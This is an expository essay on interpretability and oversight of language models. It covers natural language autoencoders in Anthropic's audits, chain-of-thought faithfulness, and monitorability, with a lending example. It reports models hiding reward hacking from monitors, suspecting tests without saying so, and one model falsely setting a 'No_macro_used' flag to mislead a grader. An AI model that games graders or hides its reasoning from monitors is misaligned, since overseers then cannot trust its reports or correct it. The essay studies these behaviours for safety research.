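After these results, the DeepMind team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a broader shift by December 2025, from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer a network's full mechanism to methods judged by whether they help with a specific safety problem. Under this approach, researchers should choose a measurable task that stands in for the problem and start with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model, reading its written reasoning or training a probe. They should develop something more complex only if these fail.

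Neel Nanda, who leads the team, gave an example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). When Anthropic studied whether a Claude model recognised that it was being tested, adding a chosen pattern to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods. Nanda had also told the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that probes were a "really boring technique" that worked.

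This policy makes failure easier to notice, since a method that doesn't beat a probe on the chosen task doesn't merit more funding. But it also leads researchers to test autoencoders where they are weakest, because when a task has a measurable answer, somebody usually already knows what to look for. The DeepMind team still allows curiosity-driven research, provided that researchers limit their time on it and then test the results on a task.

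### The dispute over reliability

Amodei was much more optimistic. In 2025 he hoped for something like an MRI scan that could find most problems in a model, and gave Anthropic the goal of detecting most of them reliably by 2027. The argument for such a scan is that a sufficiently capable deceptive model can give testers whatever answers they want, but faking its internal computation should be much harder, so safety depends on examining that computation.

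Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, replied that he used to believe this argument but now thinks it applies a double standard, because it takes the flaws of behavioural tests seriously and overlooks equally serious flaws in interpretability. Interpretability tools make errors, and researchers have no known truth to check the results against. Above all, researchers can't prove that deception is absent, because they may understand 99% of a model and still not know whether the remaining 1% contains it.

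A commenter on the essay suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could get around this by running only that part. Another replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers try to explain. Nanda added that the features might not mean quite what researchers think, so a part that seems understood could still carry something unwanted. For now, then, the suggestion describes a goal more than a way to reach it.

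Nanda's conclusion is about human researchers trying to oversee AI far more capable than themselves, and he was not very confident in it. He thought large numbers of AI systems doing research might find methods that people had not. He also doubted that behavioural tests would become highly reliable, so his argument gives no reason to prefer them in general.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) went further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, arguing that years of mechanistic research had failed to provide insight into AI behaviour because of a flawed foundational assumption. Mechanistic research does rest on a large assumption, that a network's behaviour breaks down into mechanisms people can follow. Smith and colleagues shared some of this doubt, since they were unsure whether a model contains any definite set of "true concepts" to discover.

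But "failed to provide insight" is too strong. Features helped auditors find a hidden objective, though a planted one, and revealed the question-mark problem in DeepMind's data. Neither required a full explanation of the network. The criticism is more convincing as a warning against counting on such an explanation than as a reason to stop looking inside models.

### An imperfect second check

Nanda's own answer to the reliability problem is to combine several imperfect methods. Interpretability can add to safety if it catches models that the other methods miss. Suppose behavioural tests catch 80 of 100 models with hidden objectives, and an interpretability check alone would catch 50. If the two methods fail independently, the check finds 10 of the 20 models that the tests missed. If the check usually fails for the same reasons as the tests, it might find only two.

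The Llama version gives some reason to expect different failures. Its final stage of training defeated every method that relied on the model's answers, but feature 30277 still activated when the model exploited a bias. Real chatbots may show a similar difference, as another of Nanda's commenters argued, because companies put far more effort into shaping what a chatbot writes than researchers put into their test models. However, *AuditBench* found that tools that helped the auditing agent with easier models often made it do worse on models trained more heavily not to confess.

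A second check also produces its own false alarms, which somebody has to investigate. One commenter doubted that a finding based on a model's internals would convince anyone else that the model was deceptive. That is a serious problem if the finding is meant to make a company delay a profitable product. In Anthropic's game, the team could check a feature's label because it led to documents anyone on the team could read and to habits of the model that anyone could reproduce. Investigators who find a suspicious feature in a commercial model may have no such documents, so they would need to use the feature to predict some unusual behaviour and then show that the model does it.

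## Reading Claude's internal states before release

A sparse autoencoder's features mean little until someone works out how to label them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Anthropic that instead turns a language model's activations into short descriptions in ordinary English. Anthropic had already used the tool to audit its own Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing the model.

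### From numbers to text and back

A natural language autoencoder consists of two models, both made from copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbalizer, receives the activations from one layer at a single token, without the conversation they came from, and writes a few snippets of text about them. The second, the activation reconstructor, receives only those snippets and estimates the original activations.

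Training has two stages. A fresh copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives activations in place of a word, so in the first stage the researchers gave it examples to imitate. They showed Claude Opus 4.5 many passages and asked it to guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses.

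The second stage does not use the guesses. The verbalizer describes an activation, the reconstructor rebuilds it, and reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write the kind of description that led to a small error. The reconstructor learns at the same time to make better use of the descriptions. The researchers measure success as

$$\text{score}=1-\frac{\text{average of }\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^{2}}{\text{average of }\lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert^{2}}$$

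Here *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* is the rebuilt one, and *h̄* is the average of all activations. A reconstructor that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The first stage usually scored 0.3 to 0.4, and the second raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

### Why accurate reconstruction does not guarantee true text

The formula rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "a text about cats" for activations from a text about dogs, and vice versa. If the reconstructor had learned the same swap, it would rebuild every activation perfectly from a false description. The text doesn't have to be readable either. In early experiments without the first stage, some verbalizers began writing garbled text while their scores rose.

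The first stage makes such codes less likely because both models start out using words in their ordinary sense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was not in the exact wording. However, this test would not catch the swapped cats and dogs, because a false description stays false when it is reworded or translated.

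The verbalizer's descriptions could also include conclusions that aren't in the activations. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so if the activations contained only traces of an exam question, it might still describe the model as aware of being tested. A linear probe only multiplies and adds, so it is much less able to introduce such conclusions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by other methods.

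### Foreign languages, a rigged calculator and a false label

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in a Russian reply, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, even before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish cases, the descriptions also kept mentioning the language of the coming reply and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

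This led them to suspect a fault in the training data. Someone might have translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language, which would teach the model to guess a user's "real" language from slight clues. They searched the data and found such examples. This is the most convincing check in the audit because anyone with access to the data could confirm the fault without trusting the tool. Proving that the fault caused the behaviour would still require retraining the model without those examples.

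The second case looked more like dishonesty. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave that answer. The researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive.

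The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly the features of a sparse autoencoder influence a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it influenced the answer more than a feature for the tool's 92 did. The graph supports the account of how the model arrived at 491, but it is weaker evidence about intent, which the researchers inferred mainly from where the word "deception" appeared.

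A later audit, of Claude Mythos Preview, produced a clearer sign of concealment. During training, the model had to complete a programming task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line setting "No_macro_used" to true. The descriptions contained reasoning about misleading whoever graded the task, none of which appeared in the model's output.

The researchers studied awareness of graders in Opus 4.6 with a simpler task. They asked for a random odd number, but the model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then took the description of the activations at the end of the formula and changed "reward" to "penalty". The reconstructor turned both versions of the description into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the model's own activations at that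 token. Odd answers became much more common, and a random change of the same kind had less effect.

The edit changed the model's behaviour in the predicted direction, which is good evidence that the description matched something the model used. But the behaviour varied with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public API, the interface that outsiders use.

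### Evaluation awareness that the model did not voice

A model that recognises a safety test may behave well only because it is being tested. Anthropic had encountered this problem with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had dropped to zero. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the rate rose to roughly 8% when researchers subtracted a pattern associated with evaluation awareness from the model's activations. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, which warns the testers. In the Opus 4.6 audit, researchers looked for cases where the model suspected a test but did not say so.

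In one test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him. In the example that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present, its written reasoning showed no suspicion, but one description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how common this was, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and generated a description for each token. Another model then judged whether any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Its judgments matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they graded by hand. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives some of the results.

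| Setting | Share with signs of evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool | 4% |
| Ordinary conversations on claude.ai | Under 1% |

The 4% came from two of 50 transcripts, and in both the user was discussing how to design evaluations. The rate exceeded 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion.

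Nobody can directly check what the model recognised, so the researchers changed the conditions and checked whether the measure moved as expected. One check was the comparison between tests and real use. They also added a pattern associated with testing to the model's activations, which raised measured awareness in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the pattern lowered it. They then rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every evaluation, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

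These checks rule out an arbitrary code like the swapped cats and dogs, because words about testing appeared more often when there was more reason to suspect a test. They are less able to show whether the model recognized the test or the verbalizer inferred it. A chemistry question with four lettered answers looks like an exam, and the model's activations may reveal that format even if the model concludes nothing from it. The judging model had instructions to ignore mere references to format, but these are hard to distinguish from signs of recognition. The experiment with the added pattern helps because it left the prompt unchanged, though it shows only that the verbalizer can read a pattern the researchers put there.

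The percentages also depend on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens, so they don't estimate how often the model believed it was in a test. A longer sample would have flagged more transcripts. In the blackmail test, the method detected awareness less often than the model openly stated it, because 50 tokens from a response of several thousand usually missed the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions.

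Even a perfect measure of the model's awareness of being tested would not show whether that awareness changed its behaviour. To find out, researchers have to suppress the awareness and see what the model does, as they did with Sonnet 4.5. The Opus 4.6 results give some reassurance about the tests themselves, because researchers found almost no awareness, voiced or unvoiced, in six of the nine alignment evaluations they re-examined, even without suppressing it.

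### The auditing game without the documents

Anthropic also tried the tool in its auditing game, on a Claude model with the same planted objective of pleasing reward models. This time, Anthropic tested whether an auditor could find the objective without the training documents that had revealed it.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it lacked information about the original game. To win, the agent had to discover that the target's odd behaviors exploited known errors in reward models. The researchers trained both the natural language autoencoder and a rival sparse autoencoder on general text that did not include the revealing documents.

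| Access to training data | Without natural language autoencoders | With them |
|---|---|---|
| None | Won under 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools | Won 12–15% of the time |
| All training data | Lower success rate | Higher success rate |
| Only the first stage, which included the documents | Searching alone worked well | No improvement |

In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, examined the model's activations and found a description that linked the habit to known reward-model biases. The sparse autoencoder revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea that connected them. The natural language autoencoder had an advantage because the researchers built it from a copy of the target, which had already learned about the biases. This is fair, since a company could do the same with any model it wanted to audit.

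Agents given all the training data did worse than agents given only the first stage's data. The documents were in the first stage, but the agents with all the data expected the problem to come from later training and mostly searched there. Knowing where to search therefore mattered more than having the most data or the newest tool.

The researchers also knew to look at a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through yielded references to particular habits but none to reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have to try several layers or risk missing the objective.

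The researchers judged that the grading rules from earlier work gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals, so they added a clause to credit it. This seems reasonable, since the point was to succeed without training data, but it probably also helped the new tool, which produces that kind of evidence.

A success rate of 12–15% means that most audits failed. If ten agents worked independently, there would be a 72–80% chance that at least one succeeded. But in a real audit, someone would then have to pick out the correct report from about nine others without already knowing the answer.

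### Invented details

The descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model was reading. For a passage about Korean royal history, one description named a historical source that the passage did not mention. For a rhyme about a rabbit, another quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, but the prompt contained no such line.

General claims in the descriptions are more reliable than specific ones. For Opus 4.6, the text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims that named a person or other entity, and 24% of claims about details. More training did not noticeably reduce the false claims, and it made the writing worse.

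Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found two partial ways to identify the true claims. True claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They use this test in practice, but it would not catch an error that the verbalizer makes consistently. Deleting true claims also tended to damage the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but this test is too noisy to show whether any single claim is true.

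An investigator can catch a false quotation by reading the conversation, but she has no similar record for checking claims that the model "suspects a test" or "wants to mislead the grader". These claims matter most in an audit. They are more like themes than details, which is somewhat encouraging, but the 64% figure comes from claims about texts and may not apply to claims about a model's reasoning.

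### Accurate reconstruction from false descriptions

Later in 2026, other researchers tested how much the final descriptions depend on the guesses from the first stage of training. They used Anthropic's published code on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed what Claude wrote.

The researchers' first changes were harmless. They added a sentence to every guess calling for the destruction of Carthage, and the verbalizer learned to repeat it. The second stage removed the sentence within the first 12% of training, presumably because it took up space in a length-limited description without helping the reconstructor. When the researchers asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the text of the guesses, nearly all of that disappeared too.

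They then asked Claude to make its guesses false. When the text advertised a workshop on Latin American textiles, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. The researchers compared the result with a version trained on ordinary guesses. Another Claude model judged whether each claim was true of the text.

| First-stage guesses | Reconstruction score after first stage | Final reconstruction score | Plausible claims after first stage | Plausible claims at the end |
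|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

By the end of training, the badly initialised version rebuilt activations almost as well as the ordinary one, but 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Training removed statements that were useless to the reconstructor but kept false ones that carried information. It also made the ordinary version's claims less plausible.

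One likely reason is that a small part of the description provides most of the useful information. Even when Claude invented everything else, it usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly. A version trained only on the final paragraph of each guess, which deals with that last word, scored 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor could learn to decode, as in the example of the cats and dogs.

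Qwen2.5-7B is much less capable than Opus 4.6, and the researchers used only a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's own configuration for it. The Opus 4.6 version made far more accurate claims than either Qwen version, so the experiment does not show that the Opus 4.6 version's descriptions were mostly false. But it had a lower reconstruction score, 0.61, which confirms that the score is a poor guide to truth. The audit's conclusions must therefore be supported by the separate checks. The finding about foreign languages is well supported, because the faulty training data exist. The claim that Mythos Preview was trying to mislead a grader is harder to confirm, although the false label in its program is suspicious by itself.

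### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

By the end of the year, Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its original aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier.

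Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Investigators also have more incidents to examine. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to each action. A readable description of the model's activations is useful even if it is sometimes wrong, because investigators can check it against other evidence.

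Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey considers them not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which fits the evidence from the audit. An investigator can spend days checking one description, but a monitor has to raise any alarm quickly, possibly across a huge number of conversations.

The compute required is a further obstacle, since a natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes. In May, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, or to use the method throughout a model's training. A production monitor would have to describe only some activations or use a method that takes less compute, such as a probe.

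The UK government's AI Security Institute is similarly cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026), published a day before Lindsey's update, describes many monitoring techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood.

### What an outsider can check

Anthropic chose the tools for the Opus 4.6 audit, ran them and decided which results to publish. It disclosed much that was unflattering, including invented details, an experiment it could not reproduce through its own API, and a model's apparent attempt to fool a grader. An outsider still cannot tell what it left out. The published cases are mostly leads that the researchers supported with other evidence. To judge the tool, a reader would also need to know how many leads the researchers could not support.

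Anthropic released its code, along with trained autoencoders for several open models, so outsiders can test the method in general, as the Qwen experiment shows. They cannot use these to check the findings about Opus 4.6, because they don't have its activations or training data. The public has to take even the foreign-language finding on trust, though Anthropic could easily confirm it internally.

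Claude models also did much of the work. One wrote the first-stage guesses, copies of the audited model wrote the descriptions, and others judged the claims and graded the auditing game. If Claude models share a mistaken idea of how language models think, it could go unnoticed at every step. Human graders checked samples, but they worked for Anthropic too.

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced Anthropic's plan to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. *An update on independent evaluators*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, reports that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started to receive "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company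 they evaluate. It argues that they can examine evidence it can't make public, such as commercially sensitive details of training, and share their conclusions with the public.

This arrangement could solve part of the problem, because if METR can choose which conversations to examine and report what it finds, Anthropic no longer controls which results the public sees. But if METR uses the same autoencoder, it will get the same invented details. Ensuring that someone independent can use the tool and publish the results is a matter of governance, while making the tool reliable is a scientific problem, and solving one would not solve the other.

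Outside evaluators could also test the audit itself. They could give Anthropic's auditors a mix of ordinary models and models with planted objectives, as in the earlier test with saboteurs, and publish how many the auditors classified correctly.

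## A language model's own account of its reasons

A lender that rents its language model from another company usually cannot access the model's activations, so it cannot translate them into text. Asking the model for its reasons is much easier. Suppose a lender gives a language model each applicant's file, including recent bank statements, and has it decide on the loan and write any refusal letter. The letters are polite and specific, and they cite only reasons that the law allows.

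### A lawful-looking letter

One letter tells an applicant that the lender refused her because she uses 60% of her card limit. She does use that much, and lenders commonly refuse people for it, so a regulator who read the letter would find nothing wrong. But American law requires the lender to give the reasons it actually relied on, and the CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied". The letter therefore satisfies the duty to explain only if it faithfully reports how the lender reached its decision.

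Suppose the model really refused her because her statements show monthly transfers to relatives in the Philippines, which could amount to discrimination by national origin. The lender may not know this either. An expert could find out by changing one fact at a time and rerunning the model, several times for each version because a language model can give different answers to the same file. These results are invented:

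| Version of her file | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18 |
| Card use cut from 60% to 10% | 17 |
| Transfers abroad removed | 4 |

The transfers mattered far more than the card use, so the letter gave the wrong reason. But the expert had to think of testing the transfers, and a few months of bank statements can contain hundreds of entries.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) presents a method that automates much of this search. It covers hiring, university admissions and lending, and in the lending task a language model acts as loan officer for 2,500 synthetic applications. The method compares the model's decisions on paired versions of the same application using McNemar's test, which ignores pairs where both versions got the same decision:

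$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

In the example, *b* is the number of applications that the model refused only when they included the transfers, and *c* is the number it refused only when they did not. If *b* is 60 and *c* is 20, the result is 20. Chance alone would produce a result above 3.84 about one time in 20, so a search through 20 harmless factors would probably raise at least one false alarm. The method therefore uses a stricter limit, about 9.1 for 20 factors. If a factor's result exceeds that limit and the model's written reasoning mostly does not mention the factor, the method reports it as an unmentioned bias.

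A regulator could run such a test without seeing inside the model. The result would show how the model tends to treat applicants, but the expert would still have to rerun this applicant's file to find out why the model refused her.

### Testing with planted hints

Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a lender could keep this text as evidence of the reasons for its decisions. Researchers test whether such text is faithful by adding a known influence on the answer, so they know what a faithful account should include. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

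$$\text{faithfulness rate}=\frac{\text{switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all answers that switched to the hint}}$$

For example, a model might answer B to a chemistry question, then switch to C after reading that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. Its chemical argument for C may be fluent and plausible, but it leaves out the professor's opinion, which is what changed the answer.

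Anthropic tested two models in this way in 2025, using six kinds of hints, and *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful accounts tended to be longer than faithful ones, so detail is not a sign of honesty. Further training based on whether answers were correct improved faithfulness only modestly before the gains levelled off. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

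Young repeated the test on 12 newer or comparable open-weight models. The models answered 498 questions with and without hints, in 41,832 total runs, and switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and were not strongly related to model size. A second method, which searched for words that suggest acknowledgment and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%.

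| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

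The two methods' results differ most on the expert's opinion. The word search counted any matching mention of the expert, while Claude had to judge whether the reasoning depended on that opinion. A lender could exploit the same difference by writing a letter that lists the transfers abroad among the documents it considered, without saying that they decided the case.

Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's. This doesn't show that the model became more honest, because Young used more explicit hints and a different standard for judging them, and the company hosting the model may have updated it.

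A refusal letter may be less faithful than the chain of thought that precedes it. In a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For one OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment, but their task was to select an answer, not to list their influences. A lender's model might disclose more if the lender asked for its reasons. Still, a regulator who sees only refusal letters could miss an influence that the model had acknowledged in its chain of thought.

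### Information that arrives through tools

A lender's model would probably fetch bank statements and emails through software tools instead of receiving everything in one message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues tested whether this matters in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026). They gave 15 open models information about a user's leanings, such as whether the user was liberal or conservative, and then asked a question whose answer those leanings might affect. The information came either in the user's message or through a tool, and either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails and browsing history.

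The researchers asked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the information. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the information came through a tool than when it came in the message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. The words were identical in both cases, so wording can't explain the difference. All 15 also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the information from raw material.

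A model that hardly ever follows such cues does little harm by not mentioning them. Gema and colleagues therefore also calculated how often an answer silently followed the user's leanings:

$$\text{silent influence}=\text{share of answers that follow the cue}\times(1-\text{share of those that record the decision})$$

If half of the answers follow the cue and the reasoning mentions it in 40% of those, then 30% of all answers follow the cue without the reasoning mentioning it. Models differed in how open they were about information from the user's message and information from a tool, and telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably reduce this difference. Instructing them to attribute information to its source reduced it for seven models, though sometimes only because they became less open about information in the user's message.

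The questions asked for opinions, and the researchers wrote the tool calls themselves, so the percentages may not apply to lending. But the applicant's transfers would reach the lender's model in the same form, as raw entries in a document that it fetched with a tool. Hint tests also cover only the causes that researchers plant, so a model that acknowledges every hint from a professor could still fail to mention that an applicant's neighbourhood influenced its decision.

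### Google's accidental penalty

Developers could try to fix this by rewarding models for better reasoning, but OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) had already found that this kind of training can lead a model to hide its misbehaviour. It used one language model to read another's reasoning for signs of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task. This caught far more reward hacking than checking actions and outputs alone. When the researchers also penalised those signs during training, moderate pressure improved behaviour, but under heavier pressure the model kept taking shortcuts and stopped revealing them in its reasoning.

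Google later produced a similar result by accident, when a penalty for shortcuts also affected what a model wrote in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the episode, and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures, which come from a small training run not used in any released model. The model used terms related to shortcuts 61% less often, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

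If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 1,000 at the start of training the figures would be:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 112 | 459 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 |

The model was taking more shortcuts and hiding about four times as many, but anyone who counted suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop, though two small runs are limited evidence. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the episode to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

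### The same incentive in explanation rules

Rules that reward acceptable-sounding explanations could have a similar effect on lenders, though this is an inference because the training runs involved no lenders or regulators. Suppose a lender gains €40 per applicant by letting its model count transfers abroad, and is fined €500 if a regulator finds out. The regulator always finds out if the lender's letter mentions the transfers, but only in one case in 100 if it leaves them out, which reduces the expected fine to €5. The lender does best by continuing to count the transfers but no longer mentioning them.

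The lender doesn't have to plan this. If its staff try several models and reject those whose letters draw complaints, they may choose the model that is best at leaving out embarrassing reasons, much as training did in Google's case.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, gives a general argument that training can favour undetected violations by AI agents if breaking a rule still increases their reward after penalties for the violations a monitor detects. Baum thinks better monitors help but leave the incentive in place. With a €500 fine, the regulator in the example would have to catch more than 8% of silent violations before the lender lost money on them.

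Baum also argues that training can favour motivated reasoning even if nobody grades the reasoning directly. If so, Google's policy removes one source of pressure but does not guarantee faithful text.

The law has some advantages over a training penalty. It already requires accurate reasons, and a court can question the lender's staff and punish deliberate deception more severely than the original violation. But these advantages help only if someone compares the letters with the decisions, which can be done by rerunning a sample of files with paired changes. Grading the letters on clarity and tone would strengthen the incentive to give reasons that sound good, whether or not they are accurate.

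### Written reasoning as a weaker guide

In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* described reading a model's reasoning as an imperfect but promising way to oversee AI. It warned that this opportunity might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. Evidence from late 2026 suggests the warning was justified.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has the broadest evidence. *Loss of Oversight*, published in May by its researchers Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews and a literature review to assess how AI oversight was likely to change. When testing frontier models before release, the institute then tracked the properties that make models easier to monitor. On 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some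 faster than the researchers had expected. This matters because developers typically have one AI agent monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning, as UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains.

Anthropic has noted that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. It has also had training accidents like Google's. The forum post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that these accidents make it harder to judge whether a model misbehaved on purpose, and that later models could inherit the problem if developers train them on the affected reasoning. The post adds that the damage to the claims in Anthropic's risk report is limited because Anthropic did not rely much on written reasoning for them.

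Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps. This design raises a concern because readers can check less of a model's work when more of it happens internally, even if everything the model writes is true.

Reading the model's reasoning is still worthwhile, because what it includes is much stronger evidence than what it leaves out. If the lender's model writes that the transfers abroad count against the applicant, the regulator has good reason to investigate. The regulator learns little when the reasoning doesn't mention the transfers, and will learn even less from such omissions as models write down a smaller share of their work.

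### Records of what the system did

The AI Security Institute defines monitorability to include a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence, as well as its reasoning. A lender using a multi-step agent can record the inputs, each tool use, each human approval and the outcome. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists poor audit trails among the common failures of such agents, and gives a loan decision that nobody can audit as an example of a serious failure.

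An invented record for a refused applicant might look like this:

| Time | Step | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:00 | Input | Application from Anna Berg, born 1986; model version and instructions |
| 10:02:10 | Tool call | Request for the credit file of "Anna Berg" |
| 10:02:12 | Tool result | One late payment, by an Anna Berg born in 1968 |
| 10:03:00 | Proposed decision | Refuse |
| 10:03:12 | Approval | Loan officer approves |
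| 10:03:15 | Outcome | Refusal letter sent |

Anyone who reads the record can see that the agent fetched the wrong person's file, whatever is in the letter. The record would also help if a document contained text that the model wrongly treated as an instruction, a common weakness that Syed and colleagues describe. The software around the model has to write the record, because if the model summarised its own actions, the lender would have another of the model's own accounts to verify.

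| Legal question | What the records can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Did the lender use the right data? | Every document and tool result that the agent received | Whether the source itself was accurate |
| Did a person make the decision? | Who approved it, when, and after seeing what | Whether that person gave it any real thought |
| What were the main reasons? | The exact file, instructions and model version to rerun | Which facts were decisive |
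| Did the lender discriminate? | Outcomes for many comparable applicants | Whether a difference between groups had a lawful justification |
| Who is responsible? | Which company's system took each step | How the law divides liability between the companies |

The officer approved Anna Berg's refusal 12 seconds after the agent proposed it. That suggests the officer did little more than click a button, which could help show that the decision was in effect automated and bring it under Article 22 of the GDPR. Syed and colleagues warn of "approval fatigue" when people have to confirm too many of an agent's actions. A record can show how quickly people approve those actions, but a court still has to decide how much attention the law requires.

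Records alone don't explain the decision. If the agent had fetched the right file and refused her anyway, an expert would have to rerun it with the same model to find out why. Young's results for DeepSeek-R1 suggest that a model available under the same name a year later may not be the same one. A lender that rents its model would therefore need a contract that keeps the old version available for as long as applicants can sue. It would also have to protect the records, since they contain people's bank statements.

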